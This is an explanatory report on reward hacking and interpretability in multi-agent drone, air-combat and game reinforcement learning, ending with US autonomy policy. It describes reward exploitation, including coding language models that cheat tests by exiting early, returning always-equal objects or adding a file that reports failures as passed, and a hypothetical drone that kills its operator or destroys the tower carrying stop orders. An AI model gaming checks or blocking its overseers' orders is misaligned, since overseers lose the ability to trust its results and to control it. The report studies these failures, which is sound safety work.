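The number β sets how strongly the agent imitates, and it shrinks steadily to zero during training. The scripted agents guided training only in the first 3 of 12 difficulty levels, because they are too simple for harder battles. Agents that received this guidance learned faster than those without it and won more often in the harder levels.

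This study did test a weight, β, which declines during training. Starting β at 4 gave better results early in training, but starting it at 1 led to higher final win rates. Lowering β over 300 million steps worked worse than lowering it over 100 million. Too much guidance from a mediocre teacher keeps the agent from finding a better strategy.

The results measure wins, however, not whether the agents followed doctrine. Once β reaches zero, only the reward influences further learning, so an agent that began by attacking from the flank could drop the habit if another tactic won more often. Fading out the teacher therefore does not guarantee that agents will keep following doctrine, which matters to a commander who wants it followed even if that means fewer wins.

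### Evading drones at Sandia

*Teaching drones to play tag* (Sandia Lab News, August 2026) describes a project at Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research center, that tested trained policies outside the simulator. Two evader drones try to reach a base that two pursuers defend. The pursuers don't learn and only steer to intercept their targets. The evaders learned to cooperate to make the pursuers crash into each other, which clears the way to the base.

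Christian Llanes, an intern and robotics doctoral student at the Georgia Institute of Technology, trained the evaders. He said that getting the desired behavior takes a lot of reward shaping, which he described as deciding which behaviors to reward or penalize, and by how much. The article gives no reward terms or values, and it is unclear from the article whether the evaders earned reward for making the pursuers crash or only for reaching the base. The difference would matter against another opponent, because a policy rewarded for crashes might keep trying to cause one even when it had an open path to the base.

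Sandia's team flew the policy on drones about 3.5 inches wide, which can crash without much damage. Spencer Jensen, the lead researcher, said that methods trained in simulation often work poorly on real hardware because the simulation leaves out some physics. The team therefore modeled its drones more carefully at the start, but a draining battery, the wind from a neighboring drone and small communication delays remained hard to simulate.

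### What the projects publish

| Project | Reward values published | Alternatives tested | Where it ran |
|---|---|---|---|
| RALLY | Weights, but not the definitions of the terms | None for the weights | Simulation, including one with real autopilot software |
| Relay network | None | None for the weights | Simulation |
| Leader and followers | All | None for the values | Simulation |
| ReLeGSim | None | Plan rewards against masking (no figures), one priority against three, imitation weight | Simulation |
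| Sandia | None in the article | None in the article | Small drones in an indoor laboratory |

Long training times explain some of the gaps. ReLeGSim's agent took 12 days to reach the last training level on one graphics card and 60 processors. Trying five sets of reward weights one after another on that machine would take two months, and a careful study would repeat each run several times.

If researchers record each reward term separately during testing, anyone can recombine the terms with different weights, without new training, and see whether the same method still scores highest. This wouldn't show what the drones would have learned under those weights, but it would show whether a reported advantage depends on the choice of weights. For RALLY, separate records would distinguish the targets covered from the encounters with the pursuer.

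Discarded rewards would be just as informative, like the rejected escape rewards in the air-combat study by Selmonaj and colleagues. ReLeGSim's team describes its abandoned plan rewards only in general terms, without the values it tried or examples of how the agents responded, so another team that wants drones to follow a route could easily repeat the experiment unknowingly.

Without flight tests, researchers also have a hard time telling whether a reward's balance holds outside the simulator. Suppose a collision penalty leads simulated drones to pass half a meter apart, because their positions are exact and they react instantly. If real drones drift by half a meter in each other's wind, they will collide under the same policy, however large the penalty was in training.

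## How agents exploit rewards

Reward exploitation, also called reward hacking or specification gaming, means earning a high return through behavior that the designers did not intend. For example, the drone that flew in and out of site A's zone to collect entry bonuses earned the highest return available, but the team never finished its mission.

An exact definition of reward hacking needs a standard for judging the agents' behavior. Researchers call the reward used in training the proxy, and a score for what the designers actually want the true reward. Because designers usually can't write down the true reward in full, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, define reward hacking by comparison with a base policy, which is an ordinary way of doing the task, such as a hand-written rule. Reward hacking occurs when the proxy and the true reward are positively correlated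 under the base policy, but training on the proxy produces a policy with a lower true reward than the base policy.

The required correlation excludes rewards that never made sense. If a designer mistypes a sign and rewards drones for colliding, they will collide, but they haven't exploited a reasonable proxy. The comparison with the base policy also excludes some behavior that designers would want to know about. A policy that spends half its flight collecting bonuses would not count if it still completes more missions than the base policy.

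### Other explanations for bad behavior

Designers sometimes knowingly accept bad behavior because preventing it would worsen other results. In the air-combat study by Selmonaj and colleagues, an extra penalty reduced friendly fire but led to more draws, so the team kept its original reward. A commander might prefer less friendly fire, even with more draws.

Sometimes training has failed. Rubio and colleagues' robots stood still to avoid movement penalties, giving up the larger rewards for reaching targets. Engineers can check for this by scripting the intended behavior and comparing its return with that of the learned behavior. In the entry-bonus example, looping earned more than finishing, so more training would only have made the looping more reliable. If finishing had earned more, a drone that looped would have needed more training. The check doesn't settle every case, because some known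 exploits are not the best policy under the proxy reward either, as Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) point out in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*.

An opponent can also exploit a policy whose reward is sound. In Sandia's drone tests, the pursuers had no reward and followed a fixed steering rule, and the evaders made them crash by exploiting a weakness in that rule.

The same tactic can be a success in one project and an exploit in another. Pasumarti, Bianchi and Loquercio (2025), in *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing*, gave racing drones 10 points for passing a gate in the lead, 5 for passing it behind, and 50 for completing a lap first. The drones learned to block each other, although no reward term covered blocking. Blocking increases a drone's reward because each gate is worth twice as much to the leader. The researchers wanted drones that win races,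 so they welcomed blocking as strategy, but designers of delivery drones that share a corridor would call it a fault.

After finding an exploit, a team has to decide what to repair. In *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of 26 surprising results from machine learning, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) distinguish flawed rewards from flawed simulators, though they add that the boundary is fuzzy. If the reward is flawed, the agent stays within the intended rules but earns points for the wrong thing. If the simulator is flawed, the reward may describe the aim well, but the agent achieves it through a bug or a missing limit. A flight test will usually expose a trick that relies on a simulator bug, because the trick fails in the air, but a trick that relies on a flawed reward can work just as well with real drones.

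### StarCraft: recharged shields and borrowed fighters

The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, from 2019, is a popular test of cooperative learning in small StarCraft II battles. Mikayel Samvelyan, who led the work, told Dharna and colleagues that agents earned reward for damaging an enemy's health or shields. The shields of one enemy race, the Protoss, recharge over time. The agents learned to leave Protoss units alive when they could have destroyed them, wait for the shields to recharge, and attack again.

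Suppose an enemy has 100 health points and 50 shield points, and agents earn a reward of 1 for each point of damage. Destroying the enemy earns 150 once. Removing only the shield earns 50, and the agents can repeat this each time the shield recharges. If a cycle takes 20 steps and the discount factor is 0.99, repeating it forever is worth about 275, which is more than the agents would earn by destroying the enemy.

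Dharna and colleagues write that someone patched this exploit but don't explain how. One way would be to deduct reward as the shields recover. A potential based on the enemy's remaining points would do this, so the cycles would add no net reward.

Jakob Foerster, the first author of the COMA paper, described a different exploit in the same project. In early experiments without reward shaping, rewards were rising, and the researchers thought the agents were learning to fight. When the researchers watched the battles, they saw that the agents had learned to run out of the area where the learning software controlled them. StarCraft's built-in AI then took over the units and fought well enough to earn the reward.

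Here the reward for winning was reasonable, and the flaw was in the simulator. The team changed the boundary logic so the built-in AI could no longer step in. The team could also have penalized the agents for leaving, but similar penalties worked poorly for the route rules in ReLeGSim.

A drone simulator could have the same gap. Suppose a conventional autopilot takes over when a drone leaves its assigned area, and the drone keeps earning reward while the autopilot flies. If the autopilot performs better than a half-trained policy, the drone earns more reward by leaving the area.

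### Hide-and-seek: running away and surfing on boxes

Baker and colleagues (2020) trained two teams to play hide-and-seek in a simulated playground with movable walls, blocks and ramps. One team earned reward for staying hidden and the other for finding the hiders, who had a head start. The first version of the playground had no outer boundary. The hiders learned to grab a wall and run backward forever, holding it between themselves and the seekers, so they always won. The researchers then enclosed the playground and added a penalty for going outside it.

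The teams then developed the strategies the researchers had hoped for. Hiders blocked the entrances to rooms, and seekers used ramps to climb over the walls. Later, both teams found errors in the physics. Agents could push themselves along even when they weren't touching the ground, so a seeker could climb from a ramp onto a box and ride it to the hiders' shelter. Hiders learned to push a ramp into a corner at an angle that forced it through the wall, where the seekers couldn't reach it.

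Dharna and colleagues describe no fix for either physics error. Competition makes such errors more likely to matter, because an agent that has run out of ordinary ways to counter its opponent still earns more reward by finding an unusual one. If a simulator let a drone accelerate without using thrust, the drone would learn maneuvers that no real drone can fly.

### PAIRED: apparent collusion

PAIRED (Dennis and colleagues, 2020) is a method for generating training tasks of suitable difficulty. One agent, the adversary, designs tasks, and two others, the protagonist and the antagonist, attempt them. The adversary's reward is

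antagonist's return − protagonist's return

A task that is either impossible or easy for both the antagonist and the protagonist gives a difference near zero. The adversary therefore gets the most reward from tasks that the antagonist can do and the protagonist can't yet. The antagonist also trains to widen the difference, while the protagonist trains to narrow it.

Dennis and colleagues tried this with simulated robots, letting the adversary change the forces on a robot's joints during an attempt, and training didn't work. The adversary appeared to recognize which robot it was facing. It made the task easier for the antagonist and applied much stronger forces to the protagonist. If both robots would have scored 80 on a fair task, the difference between their scores would be 0. Helping the antagonist to 90 and holding the protagonist to 10 raises the difference to 80, but the protagonist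 learns little from it.

The researchers never established how the adversary told the robots apart. It may have identified them by position once they began to move differently, and the antagonist may even have learned to return to positions that the adversary could recognize. Collusion is therefore a plausible explanation of the results, but it has not been demonstrated. Dharna and colleagues report no fix. The adversary could not treat the robots differently within an attempt if it had to choose the same forces for both before either moved.

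### The drone that killed its operator

In May 2023, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a London conference about a drone that earned points for destroying surface-to-air missile sites. A human operator had the final say on each strike and sometimes refused. Hamilton said the drone killed the operator and, after its developers penalized that, destroyed the communication tower the operator used to stop it. He later said that he had described a thought experiment and that the Air Force had never run it.

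In Davis's Business Insider article, *An AI-Powered Drone Tried to Attack Its Human Operator*, Air Force spokesperson Ann Stefanek said that the service had run no such simulation and that Colonel Hamilton's remarks were anecdotal. According to IoT World Today's *AI Drone May ‘Kill’ Its Human Operator to Accomplish Mission*, Hamilton later said that he "mis-spoke" and had been describing a thought experiment from outside the military, based on plausible outcomes.

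As a thought experiment, the story illustrates a real problem. Suppose each of six sites is worth 10 points and the operator forbids attacks on two of them. A drone that obeys earns 40 points, and one that kills the operator first earns 60. A 50-point penalty for killing the operator reduces that 60 to 10, but a drone that destroys the communications tower instead still earns 60. The penalty removes the incentive to kill the operator but not the incentive to block the operator's orders.

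The story also depends on details that Hamilton did not give. The simulator would have to include the operator and the tower as objects that the drone can destroy, and the drone would have to try those attacks often enough in training to learn that they increase its reward. The drone would also have to treat the operator's silence as permission to strike. Davis writes that a human was supposed to approve any strike. Under a strict version of that rule, a drone without an operator could never fire, so its best policy would be to protect the operator.

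No experiment was run, so the story can't show that a trained policy has ever done this, or how likely one is to do it. IoT World Today compares it with a boat-racing agent that OpenAI trained in 2016. That agent circled in a lagoon, hitting the same three targets each time they reappeared, and scored about 20% more than human players without finishing the race. This is good evidence that agents exploit badly chosen rewards, but the boat received no orders, so it doesn't show that agents evade them.

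### Thin evidence from drones and air combat

Clear accounts of reward exploitation are hard to find in the drone and air-combat papers of 2025 and 2026. The closest is Selmonaj and colleagues' escape policy, where the bonuses for keeping away could outweigh the penalty for being destroyed. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives a hypothetical example of a drone that hovers near its users to collect a coverage reward while its battery runs dangerously low.

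Some reward terms hint at problems that their designers met or expected. *BVR Sim* (Sun and Tan, 2026), an open simulator for long-range air combat, penalizes duplicate missile launches. *Zero-Shot Scalable Resilience in UAV Swarms* (2026), which studies drones that rejoin a broken network, subtracts a small amount from the reward at every step to discourage loitering. The formulas alone don't show whether each term was a fix or a precaution.

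Researchers can also miss an exploit if they rely on the reward curve. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous UAV Exploration in Wildfire Response* (2026) says the rising reward demonstrates that its drones learned to avoid fires and patrol for new ones. In the StarCraft experiments, though, reward also rose while the agents were running off the field. The wildfire paper does have better evidence, since its separate measures of drone behavior also improved over 1,000 training episodes. It counts longer episodes as progress too, but these are more ambiguous because a drone that stays far from every fire also lasts longer.

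*Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends recording real task measures separately from the training reward. *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this for collisions. In simulated races with up to eight drones, its policy had 50% fewer collisions than policies trained alone or independently. The paper also reports the one mid-air contact with a human pilot in its one-on-one races. Sun and Tan's simulator can list each reward term separately, which would help a team notice problems such as an aircraft earning most of its return from tracking opponents and little from winning.

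Failures might go unpublished for several reasons. According to *E2E-Fly* (2026), a system for training small drones, designers have no systematic guideline for rewards and rely on trial and error. A paper usually presents the reward that finally worked, so exploits found and fixed along the way go unreported. Military programs and companies have further reasons to keep failures private. Dharna and colleagues write that accounts of such failures mostly circulate as anecdotes and are seldom formally documented. Sixteen of their 26 accounts were new and firsthand, and Samvelyan and Foerster told them about the StarCraft exploits years after the experiments.

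Exploits may also be less common in these systems than in games. In Sun and Tan's simulator, a policy chooses changes of heading, altitude and speed and decides when to fire, while conventional software flies the aircraft and selects the target. The policy therefore has fewer ways to exploit the simulator's physics than the hide-and-seek agents had. Too little has been published to estimate how often drone policies exploit their rewards, or to tell whether exploits are rare or merely unreported.

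### When a proxy is safe

Skalse and colleagues asked which proxies an agent could never exploit. They call a pair of rewards hackable if there are two policies, π₁ and π₂, that the rewards rank in opposite orders:

proxy return of π₁ < proxy return of π₂, but true return of π₁ > true return of π₂

If no such pair of policies exists, the proxy is unhackable, and raising its return can never lower the true return.

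Their example is a robot that cleans a house with three rooms, each worth 1 to the owner. Suppose the robot always cleans a fixed set of rooms, and the proxy gives a reward of 1 for the attic, 1 for the bedroom and nothing for the kitchen. This proxy is unhackable because no set of rooms scores higher than another on the proxy but lower on the true reward. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because cleaning just the attic scores higher than cleaning the bedroom and the kitchen, although the owner prefers two clean rooms.

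The two-room proxy is no longer safe if the robot can act at random. Cleaning only the attic scores 1 on both rewards. A policy that always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic nine times out of ten averages 0.9 on the proxy and 1.9 on the true reward, so the proxy favors cleaning only the attic, which is the worse policy.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this is general. If two rewards never rank policies in opposite orders, some policy is best under both and another is worst under both. Each reward can be rescaled so that these policies score 1 and 0. Suppose another policy scores 0.6 on the proxy and 0.4 on the true reward. An agent could toss a coin at the start and follow the best policy on heads and the worst on tails, averaging 0.5 on both rewards. The proxy would rank the coin toss below the other policy, and the true reward would rank it above. To avoid such contradictions, every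 policy must have the same rescaled score under both rewards. An unhackable proxy must therefore either be constant, which gives agents nothing to learn from, or rank all policies exactly as the true reward does.

The result also holds for policies that choose each action with fixed probabilities in each situation, and considering only nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies doesn't avoid it. For a finite list of policies, some useful unhackable proxy always exists. But training a neural network adjusts its action probabilities continuously, so the finite case gives little reassurance. Potential-based shaping does meet the strict standard, because it shifts every policy's return by the same amount.

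The theorem assumes a finite number of states and actions, which a flight simulator only approximates. It also counts disagreements that would never matter, such as over a dishwashing robot that passes up a chance to solve climate change. Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable proxy will not necessarily be hacked, and in 2022 they judged that developers had usually avoided the problem with some care. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) describes the known cases as typically benign, though unintended. Still, the theorem rules out a general guarantee against hacking. Skalse and colleagues recommend using a learned reward to train a policy in a controlled setting, then validating the policy before using it.

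### Sudden shifts as agents become more capable

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, measured what happens when agents trained on a flawed proxy reward become more capable. They built nine such proxies for four simulations: road traffic, pandemic policy, insulin dosing and the video game Riverraid. Some proxies gave the right aims the wrong weights, while others measured an aim by the wrong quantity or only in part of the relevant area. The researchers trained networks of very different sizes on each proxy and scored the results with the true reward.

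In one traffic simulation, the true aim was a short average commute and the proxy reward was high average speed. Small networks learned to merge a car from a ramp onto the highway, which slowed the other cars slightly. Larger networks learned to stop the car on the ramp. The many cars on the highway kept their speed, so the average rose, but the stopped car never completed its commute. The true reward dropped abruptly at a certain network size, which Pan and colleagues call a phase transition.

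The true reward fell in five of the nine cases, and four of those five involved a sudden shift. More training, finer control and better observations could lower the true reward. The proxy and the true reward were usually still positively correlated, so a designer who checked only the correlation would have found little wrong. Some Riverraid agents, rewarded for surviving without shooting, exploited a simulator bug that froze their plane at the start of the level.

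The count of five depends on which true rewards the researchers chose. In the insulin case, the proxy was medical risk and the true reward was the cost to the patient. Larger networks reduced the risk but raised the cost by using more insulin. Many doctors would call that a trade-off rather than an exploit. Pan and colleagues also built the flaws deliberately, so their results don't show how often designers make such mistakes.

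The sudden shifts matter most for testing, because a drone team might approve a reward after trials with a small network and coarse maneuvers, then train a larger network that can use a loophole the small one never found. Pan and colleagues tried to detect such policies by comparing their actions with those of a trusted policy. Every detector they tested performed near or below chance on at least one task.

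The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes a similar course for language models. Early in training, higher proxy reward goes with better answers, but later, superficial features dominate the score. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025), in *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, looked for reward hacking in 15,247 training episodes across 15 environments, none described as drone missions. Its frequency depended strongly on how often agents received rewards and how well those rewards matched the true aim. Their countermeasures cut reward hacking by up to 54.6% in controlled tests, but the researchers expect more difficulty in practice, partly because of false alarms.

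Laidlaw and colleagues suggest keeping the trained policy close to the base policy by subtracting a penalty that grows as the two policies' behavior diverges. They prove that this can guarantee a minimum improvement in the true reward. Comparing actions alone can miss large differences in behavior, because a drone that turns one degree more than usual at every step barely changes its actions but ends up somewhere else. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore also compare the situations the policies reach, and this gave better true rewards in all their test environments. A swarm team could use its old hand-written rule as the base policy, but a strong penalty would also discourage useful tactics that the rule lacks.

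### Exploits that spread between coding agents

In the cases so far, each team of agents found its exploit through its own training. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models that write code can learn exploits from each other. The reward depended on whether a program passed automatic tests. A model could cheat by ending the test run early with a success signal, returning an object that tests as equal to any correct answer, or adding a settings file that reports failed tests as passed.

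Hu and colleagues gave models synthetic documents about the test system and then trained them on the flawed tests. Two of these models served as sources, one that mainly used the settings file and one that mainly used the early exit. Fourteen other models then wrote their own programs after seeing 3, 5 or 10 from a source. The researchers counted a program as a cheat only if it contained a known trick, passed the flawed tests and failed a stricter version. The table shows the percentage of cheating programs for six of the models.

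| Model that saw the examples | Settings file, 3 examples | Settings file, 10 examples | Early exit, 10 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 51.5 | 84.9 | 18.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.1 | 76.5 | 14.7 |
| Qwen3-235B | 9.2 | 40.9 | 15.6 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 15.1 | 17.4 | 12.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.2 |

Seven of the fourteen never exceeded 1.1%. The settings file spread more easily, which the researchers attribute to its resemblance to ordinary test code. On hard tasks, some models kept spreading the trick after the original source had left, and in one series the written justifications became more persuasive. Sources that had only the documents or only the training spread almost nothing, so the effect required both.

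Most flight policies cannot copy a trick by reading it, as the coding models did without further training. A network that maps positions to maneuvers doesn't read another drone's program, and its policy normally stays fixed during a mission. Drones that share one policy will all have the same exploit, but they learned it in training. The experiment is closer to swarms like RALLY, in which language models on the drones exchange proposals in text. One drone's bad plan could influence its neighbors, although Hu and colleagues did not test this. Coding agents could also carry a trick into a drone project if engineers used them to write its simulator or tests.

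When Hu and colleagues had a system choose among several candidate programs, it could select programs that cheated. The same can happen when developers train several drone policies and keep the one with the highest training reward, because exploits raise that reward.

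## Why a trained policy hides its trade-offs from a commander

Even a policy that doesn't exploit its reward can be hard for a commander to predict. Suppose one of the two drones reporting on sites A and B runs low on battery, and the commander wants to know which site the team will drop. A planner with written mission weights can check the weights, 3 and 1, and rerun the optimizer. A trained policy also gives up one objective for another at some rate, called its implicit trade-off, but nobody wrote that rate down, in the program or elsewhere.

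There are four arguments against relying on the reward function to understand a policy's trade-offs, even though the designers wrote that function down. Reward numbers don't work like mission weights. Training may not find the best policy for the reward. In unfamiliar situations, the reward stops predicting what the policy does. And in flight, the commander sees what each drone does but not the options the policy passed over. Each argument is open to reasonable objection, and none holds in every case.

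### Reward numbers are not mission weights

As an earlier example showed, discounting can favor a near site over a more important one. Suppose a drone has time for only A, worth 3 and 30 steps away, or B, worth 1 and 5 steps away. With a discount factor of 0.95, the two are worth

A: 3 × 0.95³⁰ ≈ 0.64

B: 1 × 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77

The best policy therefore sends the drone to B. At this discount factor, a site worth three times as much loses its advantage once it is about 21 steps farther away. The best policy would send the drone to A only if A's reward were above 3.6.

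That limit is in steps, not seconds. If each simulator step represents two seconds, the policy stops preferring A, the more important site, at an extra delay of about 43 seconds. If engineers later switch to one-second steps and leave the discount factor unchanged, the limit drops to about 21 seconds, probably without their noticing.

A reward's influence also depends on how often it arrives. Suppose the designer also gives a drone 0.1 for every step it spends watching a third site directly below it. Over a long watch, the discounted total approaches 0.1 / (1 − 0.95) = 2, which is more than A's reward of 3 is worth from eight steps away. The weights of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3 that Li and colleagues used in air combat are hard to interpret for the same reason.

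The conversion above took two lines, but for a full mission it requires simulating the trained policy, because the delays and the number of rewards depend on what the drones and their opponents do later. A commander may well want early reports to count more than late ones, but designers seldom choose the discount factor to express urgency. In the relay-drone study by Nguyen and colleagues, the factor of 0.95 appears in a list of training settings next to the batch size, and the paper does not connect it with how quickly the vehicles need their data. Under that factor, traffic 14 steps in the future counts less than half as much as traffic now. The weights in that study also shifted during training, so there is no single set to convert.

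### The policy may not be the best one for its reward

Even an exact conversion describes only the best policy. Training optimizes average return, which rare situations barely affect. In the example, priorities matter when a single drone must choose between A and B, and choosing A lowers the return by 0.13. If this choice arises in only one episode in 20, a policy that always picks A loses an average of 0.0065 per episode, against a typical return of perhaps 2.5. Random variation between training runs could easily hide a loss that small. Two runs with the same reward might produce one policy that goes to A and another that goes to B, and tests of average return would rate them as equal.

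Some training methods also pursue something other than the stated objective. Nguyen and colleagues define the goal as the highest discounted team reward, but their drones learn from the mix of individual reward and λ-weighted team signal described earlier. The critic's estimates in that signal cancel from step to step, just as potentials do in reward shaping. If the critic stayed fixed, a drone would therefore in effect maximize

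individual return + λ × team return

Suppose that traffic has a weight of 1 in both rewards and that λ is 0.5. A unit of the drone's own traffic then counts 1.5, and a unit of a teammate's traffic counts 0.5. The drone would gain by taking one unit for itself even if a teammate lost two, although the stated objective counts every unit equally. The real λ isn't public, so the real ratio between these weights isn't either.

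Every 20 episodes, Li and colleagues' program makes five altered copies of the policy network and tests each in ten fights. If the best copy beats the current policy's average return by more than 5, the program blends some of that copy into the policy. Assuming both aircraft receive the result reward, winning one of those fights instead of losing it changes the average by 120 before discounting, so luck in one fight can help determine which tactics the policy absorbs. The method produced strong win rates, but the reward weights alone can't account for everything the resulting policy does.

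The reward does predict choices that come up often and have a lot at stake. A competently trained team won't ignore both sites, because it would lose nearly all its return. The prediction becomes less reliable as the stakes shrink or the situation becomes rarer.

### Unfamiliar situations

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the far right. When the researchers moved it, the agent typically ignored it and ran to the end of the level, avoiding obstacles as skillfully as before. The agent had been rewarded only for reaching the coin, but during training that always meant reaching the end of the level.

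A drone team could learn the wrong priority in the same way. Suppose the more valuable site, A, lies to the north in every training episode. A policy that always flies north earns as much as one that identifies the more valuable site, so more training of the same kind would not favor one over the other. If A lies to the south on the day of the mission, the north-flying policy goes to B. The commander could read the reward function beforehand and find nothing wrong.

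Engineers can reduce this problem by varying the training situations. Langosco and colleagues found that the agent was less likely to ignore the coin when some training levels placed it at random. This helps with features that engineers think to vary, but a mission may differ in others. An optimizer can also fail in a new situation, for example if its travel times are wrong. But it still applies the written weights to the numbers it receives, and a planner can check those numbers before takeoff.

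### The rejected alternatives

When drones bid for tasks, the bids record the alternatives. A log might show that a drone bid 3 for task A and 1 for task B, and went to A. Most policy networks output something less useful to a commander, such as a probability for each possible movement.

Some networks do calculate a value for every alternative, so their alternatives are not strictly hidden. In the system of Nguyen and colleagues, each drone's network calculates 21 values at every step, one for each combination of move and transmission power, and the drone normally takes the action with the highest value. Anyone could record all 21. But these values are for actions like "north at low power" and "stay at high power", while a commander would ask why the drone left one pair of vehicles to serve another. Each value also combines traffic, participation and collision risk, so two actions with values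 of 4.1 and 4.0 may be nearly identical, or one may carry far more traffic at a much higher risk.

Selmonaj and colleagues acknowledge that deep learning systems are often black boxes and argue that the separate levels of their air-combat system make it explainable. A human observer can understand their software commander's orders to escape or attack. If an aircraft turns away under an escape order, for example, the observer knows it is fleeing, not maneuvering for a better shot. But the observer can't tell from the order how close the decision was or what would have reversed it. To discover that the software commander's reward had no term for friendly fire, the observer would have to notice that the software commander kept ordering attacks with teammates in the way, and then work out why.

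A human commander can't review every alternative under any system, since ten drones can be assigned ten tasks, one each, in more than 3.6 million ways. It helps to see the best rejected plan and how much worse it was. A planner using an optimizer can find that plan by forbidding the chosen one and running the optimizer again.

### Why behavior does not reveal a unique reward

When the reward doesn't explain a policy's behavior, the behavior may not reveal the policy's priorities either, because many different rewards usually fit the same behavior. Inferring a reward from behavior is called inverse reinforcement learning. *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) points out that even a reward of zero everywhere is consistent with any behavior, because it makes every policy equally good.

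Suppose a commander in the two-site example watches a lone drone choose between A and B many times and finds that it goes to A unless A is about 22 steps farther away. Every row of the table fits those observations. The last two columns give the best choice when both sites are equally far away but an attempt to report on A can fail.

| Value of A, if B is worth 1 | Discount factor | A works half the time | A works one time in five |
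|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 0.99 | B | B |
| 3 | 0.95 | A | B |
| 10 | 0.90 | A | A |

Under all three rewards, the drone chooses A when A is up to 21 steps farther away than B, and B when A is 23 or more steps farther. The rewards lead to different decisions when the choice involves risk instead of distance. A commander who has long watched the drone make one kind of choice may therefore have no idea how it will handle another.

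Later work looked for conditions under which behavior reveals more about the reward. *Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) studies agents whose choices are partly random, in a known way, but favor better actions. Watching such an agent in one environment can't distinguish between rewards that differ only by potential-based shaping. Watching it in sufficiently different environments, or under different discount factors, can determine the reward up to a constant. A few tests with risky options would rule out two of the three rows in the table.

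These results assume that the agent is good at maximizing its reward, or at least that its errors follow a known pattern. *Occam's Razor is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) shows that without some such assumption, an observer can't tell an agent's preferences from its mistakes by watching its behavior, even by choosing the simplest explanation. A drone that flies to B may have a reward that favors B, or it may have learned badly from a reward that favors A.

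An agent's limited observations also make its trade-offs harder to judge. The policy of Li and colleagues receives data on only the nearest enemy and the nearest incoming missile. An aircraft that turns into the path of a second missile might look willing to sacrifice itself, when its policy has no information about that missile.

### Can people predict what an agent will do?

A commander doesn't need to recover the reward if they can predict what the drones will do by watching them or reading explanations of their decisions. Researchers have mostly used video games to test whether people can predict agents this way.

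*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) tested how well 124 people without AI expertise understood an agent playing a simple strategy game. One group saw only the game. The second also saw maps of the agent's attention, the third saw bars showing how much of each type of reward the agent expected, and the fourth saw both. Only the fourth group understood the agent significantly better than the first.

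In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (Madumal, Miller and colleagues, 2020), 120 people watched agents play StarCraft II, received explanations and then predicted what the agents would do. Explanations drawn from a causal model of the game led to better predictions than two other kinds of explanation. The form of an explanation seems to matter, and a plausible explanation may do little to help people predict what an agent will do.

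In *Local and Global Explanations of Agent Behavior*, Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2021) found that people understood Pac-Man agents significantly better after watching clips of important moments than after watching randomly chosen ones. Adding attention maps to the clips mostly gave no significant improvement. A commander who gets to know a swarm on routine flights may therefore understand it poorly, because both sites are usually within reach on those flights and little depends on the choice between them.

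*Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Septon, Huber and colleagues, 2023) compared two ways of showing people an agent's trade-offs, clips of decisive moments and a breakdown of how much each part of the reward contributed to a decision. The breakdown was generally more useful for identifying an agent's priorities. Adding the clips helped when the agents being compared had only slightly different priorities.

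These experiments suggest that people can learn something about an agent's priorities, but that watching it doesn't teach them much. It is uncertain how far this applies to drones. A participant in a game study follows one agent, without time pressure or responsibility for the result, while a commander may have to anticipate a whole team in a situation that none of the clips covered. But a trained officer would have far more time to study one system than a volunteer in an experiment does.

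### Are written weights any clearer?

Explicit optimizers can surprise people too. Suppose a drone has time either for site A, worth 3, or for four minor sites worth 1 each. The optimizer sends it to the minor sites because they total 4. A commander who gave A the highest weight and expected it to come first would be wrong. With hundreds of tasks and vehicles, such effects overlap, and nobody could predict the plan by reading the weights.

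People also misjudge exact written rules. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, asked 62 people to judge whether sets of formal rules would keep an agent safe and let it complete its task in a grid version of capture the flag. They were right 45% of the time on average, about as often as if they had guessed yes or no, and they tended to accept rules that didn't work.

So a readable formula doesn't guarantee understanding, but written weights make a misunderstanding quick to correct. The commander who finds the drone at the minor sites can see that their 4 beat A's 3, raise A to 5, and get a new plan in seconds. The same edit to a trained policy's reward would require another training run. With a trained policy, the commander also can't tell whether a surprising choice came from the reward, incomplete training or an unfamiliar situation. With an optimizer, a planner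 can separately check each possible cause: the weights, the input data and the solver's approximations.

An optimizer has less of an advantage when it is slow or when its formula leaves out much of what matters. A well-tested policy with predictable behavior might then be easier to command than an optimizer whose plan changes completely after a small change in its data.

### What US policy requires

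The main US policy is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Its glossary doesn't define that phrase, and the Arms Control Association, a US research and advocacy group, noted that the earlier version didn't clarify it either.

Several provisions concern how well people understand the system. Military departments must use training and doctrine to ensure that operators and commanders understand how a system's autonomy works, and what it can and can't do, under realistic conditions. Technologies and data sources must be transparent to, auditable by and explainable by "relevant personnel", who don't have to include the commander. The interface must show which actions the operator performs and which the system performs, report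 the system's status, and provide clear procedures for switching functions on and off.

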